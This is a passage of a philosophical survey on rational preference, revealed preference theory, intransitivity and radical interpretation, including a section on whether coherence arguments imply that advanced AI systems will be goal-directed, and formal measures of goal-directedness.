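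Pauer-Studer finds something Kantian in Sen's view of rationality because, like Kant's, it requires people to examine their ends. Sen gives the example of a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife. If the man switches to a sharp knife, he has chosen a better means, but few people would call him rational. Pauer-Studer thinks Sen can require this scrutiny without accepting Kant's claim that practical reason commits us to morality. That is also the position of anyone who agrees with Korsgaard that the instrumental principle is not enough but doubts that reason dictates particular ends.

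### Preferences as states of mind

The philosopher Daniel Hausman would include the prisoners' rule in their preferences. He holds that a preference in economics is a total comparative evaluation, which ranks alternatives by everything the person considers relevant, including moral commitments. It is a state of mind that, together with her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, causes her choices. She need not have thought the ranking through, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

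Hausman's best argument is that economists need preferences between things that nobody chooses between. Suppose you move first in a game and your opponent then decides the outcome. To choose well, you have to consider how much you would like each outcome he could choose, although you will never choose among them yourself. Similarly, voters' preferences about who wins explain how they vote, but no single voter chooses the winner. A defender of revealed preference might appeal to what people *would* choose if they could. Hausman replies that when we say someone would choose toast over bran flakes if she believed both were on offer, we attribute to her a current disposition that depends on belief, and he counts such a disposition as a mental preference.

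He also objects that if preferences are choices, they cannot explain choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, likewise defend the view that preferences are real phenomena underlying behaviour, and that behaviour is only evidence of them. They compare preferences to electrons and electromagnetic fields.

This changes what makes it true that Howard prefers to avoid the injections, but it does little to explain how he could fail. Economists model people as choosing what they most prefer among the options they know about, and Hausman's total evaluations include every influence on choice except beliefs and constraints. If fear of the needle influences Howard's choice, it counts towards his ranking, so he prefers to refuse. Beck observes that, on this view, nobody chooses against her preferences. Hausman regards the link between preference and choice as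 an idealisation that real people may not fit, but within the model Howard still does what he most prefers, as he also does if his preference is simply his refusal. To find him at fault, we would need a narrower state than a total evaluation, such as the lasting desires Sinhababu appeals to.

### Preference as a summary of choice

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) defends the economists' usage against most of these philosophers. Thoma accepts that the theory has to say something about belief, but only in describing the options. We should describe Sam as choosing what she took to be avocado cream, and can then still identify her preference with her choice. This description includes Sam's beliefs, but not the motives that philosophers such as Hausman want to include.

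Thoma leaves motives out because they vary so much. People choose from habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long calculation, and psychologists disagree about how all this works. Economists have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If she is right, a theory that summarises choices can cover all of these cases, as long as the choosers respond consistently to what they believe or perceive. It may cover far more cases than a theory that attributes evaluations to them.

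Thoma also thinks that the mental preferences philosophers propose often don't exist. Suppose a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To treat her as consistent, a decision theorist has to assign her a preference for coffee on a morning without an important meeting, and for tea on a morning with one. (Sen raised the separate problem in 1993 of how far economists may go in redescribing options like this.) But on the first morning she probably wasn't thinking about meetings and just wanted coffee. Thoma concludes that the woman's ordinary desires explain her choices, and that the theorist's detailed preferences are a convenient record of those choices, from which we may try to infer her desires.

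Beck replies that a preference need not be a conscious thought. It could be whatever mechanism makes her take coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, and most of that mechanism may be inactive on any given morning. If we have watched her only on quiet days, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea summarises her choices perfectly. But it is already false as a claim about the mechanism, and it will wrongly predict that she takes coffee before her next meeting. Economists therefore have a good reason to care about what produces choices, at least when they want to predict behaviour in new circumstances.

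Beck's other objection is less convincing. Thoma's rule is to include a feature in an option's description whenever the woman would choose differently if she believed it were absent. Beck argues that these features are the ones her motives respond to, so the rule relies on the information about motives it was supposed to avoid. But an economist could find out that meetings affect her choice, and that the colour of the cup does not, without knowing why. He would need to know what she believed about her day, as Thoma has already granted.

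Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that the charge that choices cannot explain themselves assumes the wrong account of explanation. On the account she prefers, we can explain things by bringing many of them under a single pattern. We learn something from a ranking that accounts for thirty shopping trips at thirty sets of prices that we don't learn from a list of the receipts, even if the ranking doesn't identify a cause.

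Thoma's interpretation suits an economist who wants to forecast how many patients like Howard will come for treatment. She can record that he prefers to avoid injections and mean only that he avoids them when he has the choice. Korsgaard's argument does not apply to her, because she has not said what Howard's ends are or that he is rational to pursue them. It would apply if she also said that Howard, by staying away, got what he most wanted.

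## Can any behaviour be described as consistent?

The weak axiom rules out some combinations of choices, but choices can violate it only if they concern the same options, and it isn't always obvious when options are the same. The woman who bought more milk while her grandchildren were staying, and more bread the week after, seems inconsistent if all milk counts as the same good. Her choices don't conflict if milk for a full house and milk for one person are different goods, because she then never faced the same two bundles twice.

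Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, gives the example of a dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last one in the fruit basket, but takes one when there are two. If *x* is having nothing, *y* is having a particular apple and *z* is having the other one, she chooses *x* when the options are *x* and *y*, but *y* when the options are *x*, *y* and *z*. The first choice reveals a preference for *x* over *y*, and the second a preference for *y* over *x*. Together they violate the weak axiom, although she simply likes apples and is too polite to take the last one.

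A theorist can remove the conflict by describing her options more finely. Taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another then become different options. She prefers taking an apple while leaving another to having nothing, and having nothing to taking the last apple. Philosophers call this individuating the options, which means deciding what counts as one option or two.

Beliefs, as well as manners, can make a choice depend on what else is available. In an older example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. He may infer from the frog's legs that the kitchen is good enough to cook a steak properly. His beliefs about the steak have changed, while his tastes have stayed the same.

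Sen argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. He does not conclude that people are always consistent. A guest who wanted to annoy her host might take the last apple but take none when there were two. Those choices would make sense given her aim, and the polite guest's choices would not. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) concludes that it is.

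### Maurice's circle

The philosopher John Broome considers circular preferences. His character Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly when he could have gone climbing. He does not worry that choosing Rome over the mountains is cowardly, because it seems cultured to him.

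These preferences are not transitive, and a standard argument says that this makes Maurice exploitable. Suppose he holds a ticket for Rome and would pay a pound for each swap to something he prefers. He pays to stay at home instead, pays again to go mountaineering, and pays a third time to go to Rome. He is back where he started and three pounds poorer. Yet his reasons make sense, and if staying at home counts as two options, the circle turns into a ranking:

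home when he could have gone to Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home when he could have gone climbing.

Broome noticed that the same trick works for everyone. Suppose someone prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. If we split *A* into "*A* when the alternative is *B*" and "*A* when the alternative is *C*", and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, the preferences are transitive.

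Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because how he feels about each share depends on which other share he could buy instead. Few people would call this rational, but his preferences form a consistent ranking if Fiat offered alongside Renault is a different investment from Fiat offered alongside Volkswagen. If a theorist may use any difference to treat options as distinct, nobody can violate transitivity. Economists partly answer Korsgaard by saying that a set of choices can be inconsistent even when no single choice is. That answer therefore depends on someone deciding which differences count.

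### Which differences may matter?

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, uses this problem against Hume's followers. For Broome, a Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some patterns of preferences are irrational, while an extreme Humean does not. The moderate Humean thinks, for instance, that preferences must be transitive. She also thinks that if you prefer the result of one action to that of another, and have no intrinsic preference between the actions themselves, it is irrational to prefer the action whose result you like less.

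Broome argues that transitivity rules nothing out unless there is a limit on how finely options can be split, and he states the limit in two ways. His principle of individuation counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, a theorist may split outcomes as finely as he likes, but people must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in that way. Broome regards these as essentially the same condition. Under either version, Maurice is consistent only if it is rational for him to care about the cowardice, and Herb is inconsistent if it is not rational to care which other shares are on offer.

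A Humean cannot accept the limit in either form, because requiring Herb to be indifferent between Fiat alongside Renault and Fiat alongside Volkswagen makes a particular preference irrational, whatever else he prefers. The rule about means does not supply the limit either, since it concerns how people can get the results they want, not which differences between results they may care about. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes Broome's conclusion that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

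Filipović objects that Broome's limit is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice goes climbing for a different reason. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after turning down the real thing. Broome ties the limit to goodness, so we have to ask whether feeling silly makes the evening at home worse. But that seems to depend on whether it is rational for Maurice to mind, which is what the limit was supposed to determine. And if feeling silly counts, it is unclear why Herb's dislikes should not, since both are unpleasant feelings about an alternative. This is a good objection to how Broome sets the limit, but it doesn't show that a moderate Humean can do without one.

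### Dreier's reply

James Dreier hopes to defend the Humean view, and he thinks Maurice's own concerns can supply the limit, so that nobody else has to decide what Maurice is allowed to care about. In *Rational preference* (1996), he suggests asking Maurice whether he prefers climbing to staying at home because he cares about what it means to turn down a climb in particular. If so, staying at home really is two options for him. If he had not noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed but did not care, they are irrational.

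Dreier makes the test more exact by considering preferences that nobody could act on. Maurice ranks "home when the alternative is Rome" above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering. If his preferences are transitive, he must also rank "home when the alternative is Rome" above mountaineering. He can never make that choice, because the alternative to staying at home would then be mountaineering, not Rome. But he can imagine being at home with no question of cowardice, and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would, his preferences are transitive, but if he would still rather be climbing, they are intransitive even on the finer description.

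This reply has a drawback for Humeans. Dreier accepts that no one could reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour alone. Two choices happen at different times, so their options always differ in some way, and an observer cannot tell from the choices whether the person cares about that difference. This agrees with Sen's claim that consistency depends on something outside choice, but Dreier thinks the person's own attitudes are enough to determine it.

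Dreier also thinks that "maximise your expected utility" is misleading advice. If someone violates the axioms, no utility function represents her preferences, so she has nothing to maximise, and if she obeys them, she is already maximising. Any guidance therefore has to come from the axioms, which people can violate only if there is a limit on how finely options can be split.

Mamou argues that Dreier's test gives the wrong result for some people. He imagines Mauricette, who prefers Rome to the mountains because she loves the city, and the mountains to home because she loves skiing. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences run in the same circle as Maurice's and seem just as reasonable. Yet she need not prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to the mountains, because she sees Rome, not home, as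 two options. Mamou admits that Dreier could test every comparison of this kind, but he thinks this would demand too much of people. The objection shows that the test has to follow the person's actual reason, which Dreier already asks Maurice for in his original question.

Filipović's objection is more serious. Herb may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and all his other comparisons may also be as Dreier's test requires. He would then pass the test, but his preferences would look as arbitrary as before.

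A Humean can answer by asking what Herb wants. If he wants only a higher return, the other shares on offer make no difference to how well Fiat shares serve that end, and he is failing by his own standard. If he minds buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, he wants something besides a return. He is then an odd investor, but a Humean has no reason to call him inconsistent. This reply seems right, but it relies on knowing what Herb wants independently of what he chooses. Filipović prefers to stop splitting options and accept that transitivity is required only in some kinds of decision. Maurice could then be intransitive and rational, but we would need to know what kind of decision a person faces before criticising their preferences.

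### How Broome's argument differs from Korsgaard's

Korsgaard and Broome both argue that a modest requirement on how attitudes fit together cannot stand on its own. But Korsgaard's argument depends on identifying a person's end with what she actually pursues. A follower of Hume can reject that premise by treating ends or preferences as states of mind that people sometimes fail to act on. This reply does not defeat Broome's argument, because even if Maurice's preferences are states of mind that he sometimes acts against, we still have to decide whether staying at home is one object of preference or two.

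Broome's argument also creates a difficulty for Sinhababu. He can call Howard irrational because Howard's lasting aversion to injections has a strength of only 4, although it moves him with a force of 12 at the clinic. This assumes that an injection is the same thing whether it is distant or imminent. A theorist could instead give Howard two lasting aversions, one of 4 to distant injections and one of 12 to imminent ones. Howard would then be acting on his strongest lasting desire, and his refusal would be rational. Dreier's question helps here because we can ask Howard whether the sight of the needle is part of what he minds or only makes him lose his nerve. Howard admits that a long life matters more than avoiding the injections, which suggests that he has only lost his nerve.

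Korsgaard's conclusion is also stronger than Broome's. She thinks that reason must require people to have some ends, whereas Broome needs only the claim that some differences may not rationally matter to them. Someone could agree that it is irrational to care which other shares are on offer and still think that people may want anything else they like, including an early death. Broome's argument doesn't settle whether reason requires prudence or morality. A Humean may also choose the other side of Broome's dilemma and become an extreme Humean. On Sugden's reading, Hume would have had little reason to resist this position, because he took desires to be feelings, which cannot contradict one another.

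### A robot that only twitches

The same problem arises in predictions about artificial agents. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales discusses a simple argument, inspired by Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that we should expect advanced AI systems to behave as if they were maximising expected utility. Otherwise someone could exploit them, as a travel agent might exploit Maurice, and a sufficiently capable system would avoid that. Some infer from this that such systems will pursue goals, and that the result could be disastrous if those goals are even slightly wrong.

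Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects to the inference from maximising utility to having goals. Let *h* be a history, a complete record of what has happened so far, and let *a* be an action. An agent's policy says which action it takes after each history. For any policy whatever, we can define a utility function:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

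An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, so after three steps it has 3 points. An agent that departs from the policy once has at most 2. The policy therefore maximises *U*, whatever the policy is. Shah notes that other writers had given this construction before him.

His best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. He also describes an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", and one that follows a random list of actions. All three maximise a utility function, but none seems to be trying to achieve anything. No one could exploit them either, because it is hard to say what they would lose. Katja Grace makes a similar point about people in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A traveller who pays an airline and ends up back where she started does not feel cheated, because she wanted the trip.

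If the robot's motor jams on Thursday, we can choose a utility function that awards a point for jamming on Thursday. If we always choose the function to fit the behaviour, the robot cannot fail to maximise its utility, just as Howard cannot fail to pursue his end if his end is whatever he pursues. A history records what the agent was offered as well as what it did, so a utility function over histories can split options at least as finely as Maurice's ranking did. We could ask Maurice which differences he cared about, but the robot has no reasons to report.

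Shah agrees that nobody would build an intelligent system that only twitched. He claims that intelligence alone does not imply having goals, so anyone who expects AI systems to have goals must also appeal to facts about how people build them. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, concluded that Shah was broadly correct but that the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested.

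### What the restrictions cost

We can give the claim content by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time, not on how that state came about. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It has the fruit it started with and three pence less. A utility function over fruit and money can make every swap an improvement only if the agent prefers having less money. So to call the agent inconsistent, we still have to assume that it doesn't prefer this, just as economists assumed that the shopper would rather have more bread and milk.

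The restriction also excludes many ordinary concerns. Maurice sitting at home on Saturday may be the same state whether or not he turned down a climb, so his reason for going climbing would no longer count. An agent's utility could not depend on whether the money in its account was earned or stolen, or whether it had kept a promise. We could let the state include memories and bank records, but then it would again include much of the history. Shah thinks utility over states cannot capture everything we are interested in, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system's utility would take this form.

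Another approach appeals to simplicity. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that every object in the universe perfectly maximises some utility function, the one that assigns 1 to whatever the object causes and 0 to everything else. But he argues that when it is a *good idea* to model something as maximising utility, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person modelling it. We would need the whole list to write down Shah's function for the agent with the random list, so we would learn nothing new from the function. By contrast, "it is trying to win" is a short description of a chess program, and it helps us predict moves in positions we have never seen. Shah accepts part of this. He expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function would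 have to be fairly simple.

But a short description is not enough. "One point for every twitch" is very short, yet it doesn't fit what the robot does when twitching now would prevent it from twitching later. An agent trying to twitch as often as possible would keep its battery charged and stay away from the edge of the table, whereas this robot twitches until it falls off. We can make the function fit by adding that the robot scores nothing after its first missed twitch. (Shah's function needs a similar addition if an agent can affect how long it keeps running.) The longer function fits the robot perfectly, but only by restating that the robot twitches whatever happens.

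A preference for simplicity has drawbacks too. A function's simplicity depends on the language we write it in, and Fernandez's phrase "at least to you" makes goal-directedness depend partly on the observer. Some agents also have complicated ends. An observer who insisted on the simplest account of Maurice might leave out his worry about cowardice and call him inconsistent. A theorem also shows that simplicity alone cannot separate an agent's goal from its mistakes.

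Grace, writing for AI Impacts, takes a third approach. She accepts that an agent could be coherent without being goal-directed, but argues that coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. If a system already cares somewhat about results and finds that it is spending resources only to end up where it started, it has a reason to stop. Training can have a similar effect, since rewarding a system for its results tends to remove behaviour that wastes resources.

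This is a plausible prediction about systems that people build to get things done, but it rests on the assumption that the system, or whoever trains it, already cares about results. Shah makes the same point about Omohundro, who starts by assuming that an AI system "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". An observer who has only watched the robot twitch lacks good grounds for that assumption, though someone who knows how a system was trained may have them.

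## Is an agent's end whatever best explains its behaviour?

Anyone can write a utility function that fits the twitching robot perfectly, but it explains nothing. A natural response is to count something as an agent's end only if it belongs to the best overall explanation of what the agent does. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett defended versions of this idea. Davidson and Lewis asked how an interpreter could make sense of a person from scratch, and Dennett also applied a similar method to animals and machines.

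On this view, we can infer very little about an agent's end from a single action, because an interpretation has to make sense of everything the agent does and would do. Korsgaard's argument against Hume needs the premise that a person most wants whatever she actually pursues. An interpreter can reject that premise if the rest of her conduct supports an end that she is now acting against.

### Working out beliefs, desires and meanings together

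Davidson explains an action by citing a belief and a desire that together made it reasonable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes the switch will turn it on. An interpreter who starts from scratch knows neither the belief nor the desire.

Asking the person does not help if we don't yet understand his language. Suppose a stranger says "Es regnet" whenever it rains. We conclude that the words mean "it is raining" because we assume that he notices the rain. Someone who assumed that he was always wrong about the weather could conclude that the words mean "it is dry". Davidson argues in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter therefore has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs at the same time.

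A principle of charity rules out the perverse reading. Davidson's interpreter assumes that people mostly believe what is true and want what is good, by the interpreter's own standards. According to *Problems of Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thought that any rational being must share many of our desires as well as many of our beliefs.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind. From these facts we have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis lists six constraints on the solution, and two of them matter most for Karl's ends. Charity requires that Karl believe what he ought to believe, given his evidence, and desire what he ought to desire. Rationalisation requires that his beliefs and desires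 give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each of his actions has the highest expected utility of those available to him.

Charity can favour one interpretation over another when both fit an agent's choices equally well. The two women in the earlier example made identical choices between tickets for a taxi ride, although one thought the chance of rain was three-quarters and the other thought it was a half. If both have just read a reliable forecast of a 75 per cent chance of rain, charity favours attributing to both the belief that the chance is three-quarters. To conclude that the second woman thinks it is a half, we would need to find something in her history that led her to discount the forecast.

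Lewis asks "how do the facts determine *these* facts?", and stresses that he is not asking how anyone could find them out. He imagines an interpreter who knows all of physics only to dramatise the question. He is therefore answering the metaphysical question about ends. On his account, it is true that Karl wants something because the best interpretation of him includes that desire.

### Failure against a background of success

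Rationalisation on its own would bring back Korsgaard's problem. Lewis lets desires change over time, so an interpreter who had to make every action the best one by the agent's lights could say that, as the nurse unwraps the needle, Howard wants above all to avoid it. But Lewis asks the attitudes to fit his principles only "for the most part, more or less", and charity counts against this interpretation. Howard learned nothing between booking the injections and pulling his arm away, so if he stopped wanting a long life in that time, his values changed for no reason that we can find. Suppose he also looks both ways when he crosses the road, pays into a pension, and is furious with himself that evening. An interpreter can make sense of nearly all of this by saying that he wants a long life and failed to act on that desire at the clinic.

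The constraints may not always favour one interpretation. Lewis mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case where no interpretation satisfies every constraint and several compromises do about equally well. If Howard were like the thief, there might be no fact about whether he failed to pursue his end or briefly gave it up.

Lewis found another source of failure in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he argues that we should interpret a whole kind of creature together. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. A hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. A defective calculator can be in the same state, and so have that number in its register, even though the state has different effects in it. Similarly, if the pianist is in a state that leads most people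 to practise, she may want to learn even if nothing she does would support that interpretation. Such cases have to be exceptional, because if hardly anyone in that state practised, it would not be a desire to learn. Lewis admits that it is odd for one person's desires to depend on what happens in other people, but he accepts this in order to allow exceptions.

Davidson describes how a person might act against his own judgement. He borrows an example from Freud, in which a man trips on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, the man realises that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he goes back and moves it. So far he has acted sensibly. Davidson then supposes that the man decides that going back is not worth the trouble, all things considered, and goes back anyway. His wish to move the branch is a reason for going back. It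 also causes him to ignore his own conclusion, but it is not a reason to ignore it.

We are used to one person's desire causing another's without being a reason for it. In another of Davidson's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, and you develop a craving to see it. Davidson suggests that the same thing can happen inside one mind, if we think of it as loosely divided into parts. Howard's fear could then make him set aside his judgement that he should have the injection, without giving him any reason to do so. He need not be mistaken about anything.

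Davidson also warned that if we explain an irrational action too well, we make it look rational, but if we attribute too much incoherence to someone, we lose our grounds for attributing any beliefs or desires to him. A man who had never done anything for the sake of a long life, and never would, could not fail at it in Davidson's sense, because nothing would make it one of his ends. Korsgaard's comparison with grammar has the same consequence.

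### The intentional stance

Dennett calls his method the intentional stance. We work out what a system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. We could instead take the physical stance and calculate from the laws of physics, or the design stance and rely on how the system is built to work. Someone playing chess against a computer couldn't predict its moves by calculating the currents in its chips. She assumes that it is trying to win and will notice if she leaves her queen undefended.

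Dennett thinks we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. He uses a lectern to show why not everything has goals in any interesting sense. We could predict that the lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay put. Saying that the robot "wants to twitch" adds just as little to what we know about it.

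This approach also allows for failure. If a programming error makes the chess computer give away its queen, we explain the move by the error and still expect the computer to try to win the next game. We could not explain every move as an error, because if the computer moved at random, we would have no reason to say it was trying to win.

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson distinguish Lewis's realism from a view they find in Dennett, that people project beliefs and desires onto what is fundamentally a physical system. The difference matters when two interpretations explain an agent's behaviour equally well.

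### When interpretations tie

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the worry about ties to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that there is no uniquely correct way to translate a language. Someone who treats goals as aids to prediction can accept a tie and use whichever interpretation is more convenient, but for Lewis a tie threatens the claim that Karl has definite desires. He replies that if anyone proved that two interpretations could perfectly satisfy all the constraints found so far, it would only show that there were more constraints to find. He calls this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it. By 1983, he also held that if ties do occur, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the tied interpretations conflict. We can then attribute to him either only what they all agree on or everything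 that any of them includes.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that the constraints are strong enough. They argue that an interpreter who relies on existing decision theory will find several interpretations that fit, or be unable to interpret ordinary people at all, or need information that physics cannot supply.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Davidson and Lewis both admired, shows how a tie can arise. People in this theory rank propositions by how much they would like them to be true. If we give a proposition that is bound to be true a desirability of 0, then for a proposition *s* that someone cares about,

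probability of *s* = 1 ÷ (1 − desirability of *s* ÷ desirability of not-*s*).

Suppose a woman has applied for a job, and we assign a desirability of 3 to her getting it and −1 to her not getting it. The formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 3), so she thinks her chance is a quarter. Another interpreter assigns 3 and −3, and concludes that she thinks her chance is a half. If he adjusts his account of her other attitudes to match, the two interpretations agree on how she ranks every proposition. Her rankings rule out such alternatives only if there is no limit to how good or bad things could be for her.

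Interpreting her charitably might break this tie too, if we knew what she had heard about the other applicants. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three charitable people with different beliefs and desires would interpret the same woman in three different ways. Still, she wants the job on both of the tied interpretations, which differ only in how much she would mind not getting it and how likely she thinks she is to get it. The objection casts serious doubt on whether she has a particular end only if equally good interpretations differ on whether she has it.

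### The man who turns on radios

A different difficulty comes from Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees is off, but not in order to hear anything. Apart from whether he has any reason to do this, we can ask whether he *wants* the radios to be on. He does if a desire is basically a disposition to bring something about, as Pineda-Oliva argues in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*.

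An interpreter can test whether the man wants radios to be on by looking at what else he does. If he did want this, we would expect him to replace dead batteries, object when somebody switched a radio off, and learn how to work unfamiliar models. If he does none of these things, attributing that want to him leads to false predictions, and a tic is the better explanation.

If he does all of these things and still sees nothing good in it, the interpreters disagree. Dennett could attribute the desire because it predicts so much. Davidson thinks that a reason has to show what the agent saw in his action, and this man saw nothing in it. Lewis's interpreter must weigh rationalisation, which favours the desire, against charity, which counts against it because it makes so little sense to us. It seems right to call it a desire, since it organises so much of his behaviour.

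### Measuring how well a goal predicts

Dennett never said exactly how much a goal has to help us predict behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) made his idea quantitative. On their measure, a decision is more goal-directed towards a utility function the better we can predict it by assuming that it optimises that function.

Their main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right, each equally often. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves one way or the other. To measure how far it is directed towards getting cheese, we begin by listing every success rate it could have. For each rate, we find the most random policy that achieves it, so that we assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. We then pick the policy on this list that best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and compare its predictions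 with those of someone who guesses at random among the *n* available options:

score = average of [log₂(probability the policy gives to the actual move) − log₂(1/*n*)].

If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *q*, and the policy predicts this with probability *p*, the score is

*q* log₂ *p* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*) + 1,

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. A mouse that moves at random scores −½ − ½ + 1 = 0 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit. A mouse that goes towards it nine times in ten scores about −0.14 − 0.33 + 1, or 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for a mouse that succeeds eight times in ten. They use natural logarithms and get 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, which is about 0.28 bits.

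The mouse that succeeds nine times in ten can therefore have a goal and sometimes fail to pursue it. Davidson and Lewis wanted to allow this kind of local failure against a background of success, which the score measures. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence the behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Ten such choices give about 5.3 bits on average, which corresponds to odds of roughly 40 to 1.

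A mouse that runs away from the cheese nine times in ten also scores 0.53 for the utility function that rewards getting cheese, because its failures are just as hard to attribute to chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make the score negative in such cases. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese only half the time, so it scores 0 for cheese. But it scores 1 for being on the left, whether it likes the left or has a bad leg that makes it veer that way.

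Nearly anything can also get a perfect score if we choose the wrong variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any agent whose actions are not random is maximally directed towards some utility function defined on those actions, much as the twitching robot maximises a function that rewards twitching. They therefore recommend using variables that leave out the actions themselves, such as where the mouse ends up. They add that it would not be very informative to measure how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes.

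### Consistent with a rational agent

We can also ask whether a system behaves as a perfectly rational agent with some goal and some beliefs would, rather than how much a goal helps us predict its behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist attributes to the system possibly false beliefs about its surroundings and the goal of making some event happen at least once. The attribution is permissible if, supposing the beliefs were true, no other behaviour would make the event more likely.

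They prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, such as the trivial one that the system believes it will succeed whatever it does. They also prove that if a system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is an attribution on which no other behaviour would do as well. The theorist can say that the system believes any departure from what it does would destroy its chance of success for ever. No attribution can single out random behaviour in this way, because if tossing a coin between two options is as good as anything else, then each option is as good as the coin toss.

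This is like the twitching robot's utility function, but with the peculiarity in the robot's beliefs instead of its goal. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues conclude that it is doubtful whether behaviour can, in principle, distinguish agents from other systems. They agree with Dennett that some attributions are more useful than others, but say that their framework cannot yet rank them.

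The framework is more informative about how an agent's beliefs should change over time. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. Its first move has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and taking it to a room where pressing button A would bring another success. If the move fails, the agent arrives in an identical-looking room where only button B works. It cannot tell whether it has succeeded. It should press B, even though it is probably in the room where A works, because if it is in that room, it has already succeeded. McGregor and colleagues show that agents like this can always act as if they had not succeeded yet. A theorist who saw the agent press B could say either that it believes it is in the second room, or that it believes it is probably in the first but does not need another success there, since it would press B in both cases.

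Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, apply a stricter test that examines a machine's internal states. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters.) They try to match each internal state to a belief. The match is consistent only if changes in the states correspond to updating the beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, and the machine always takes the best action given the matching belief.

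One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden switch is up. Suppose the number is 1. On their interpretation, the machine's next action leaves the switch equally likely to be up or down. The machine then receives a signal that occurs nine times in ten if the switch is up and four times in ten if it is down. The probability that the switch is up should therefore become 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.20), or about 0.69, which is what the machine's number becomes. Most ways of assigning beliefs to the machine would fail this test at some step.

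Biehl and Virgo point out that a consistent interpretation need not be a correct one. There may be no switch, in which case the machine is reasoning well from false beliefs, like Korsgaard's drinker who mixes a martini from vinegar. But neither framework, in its basic form, allows the machine to be practically irrational. An attribution counts only if the system does what is best given the attributed goal and beliefs, so a theorist who found a lapse would have to look for a different goal or different beliefs. The frameworks could therefore describe Howard as mistaken, but not as wanting a long life, knowing what it takes and still pulling his arm away.

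McGregor and colleagues relax this requirement by also comparing an agent only with others that share its limitations. They discuss a driver who cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit, and whose best available policy is to turn off at random. We can then say that an agent does as well as its memory allows. This helps with machines that have little memory, but not with Howard, who has not forgotten anything.

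### Does the result depend on the observer?

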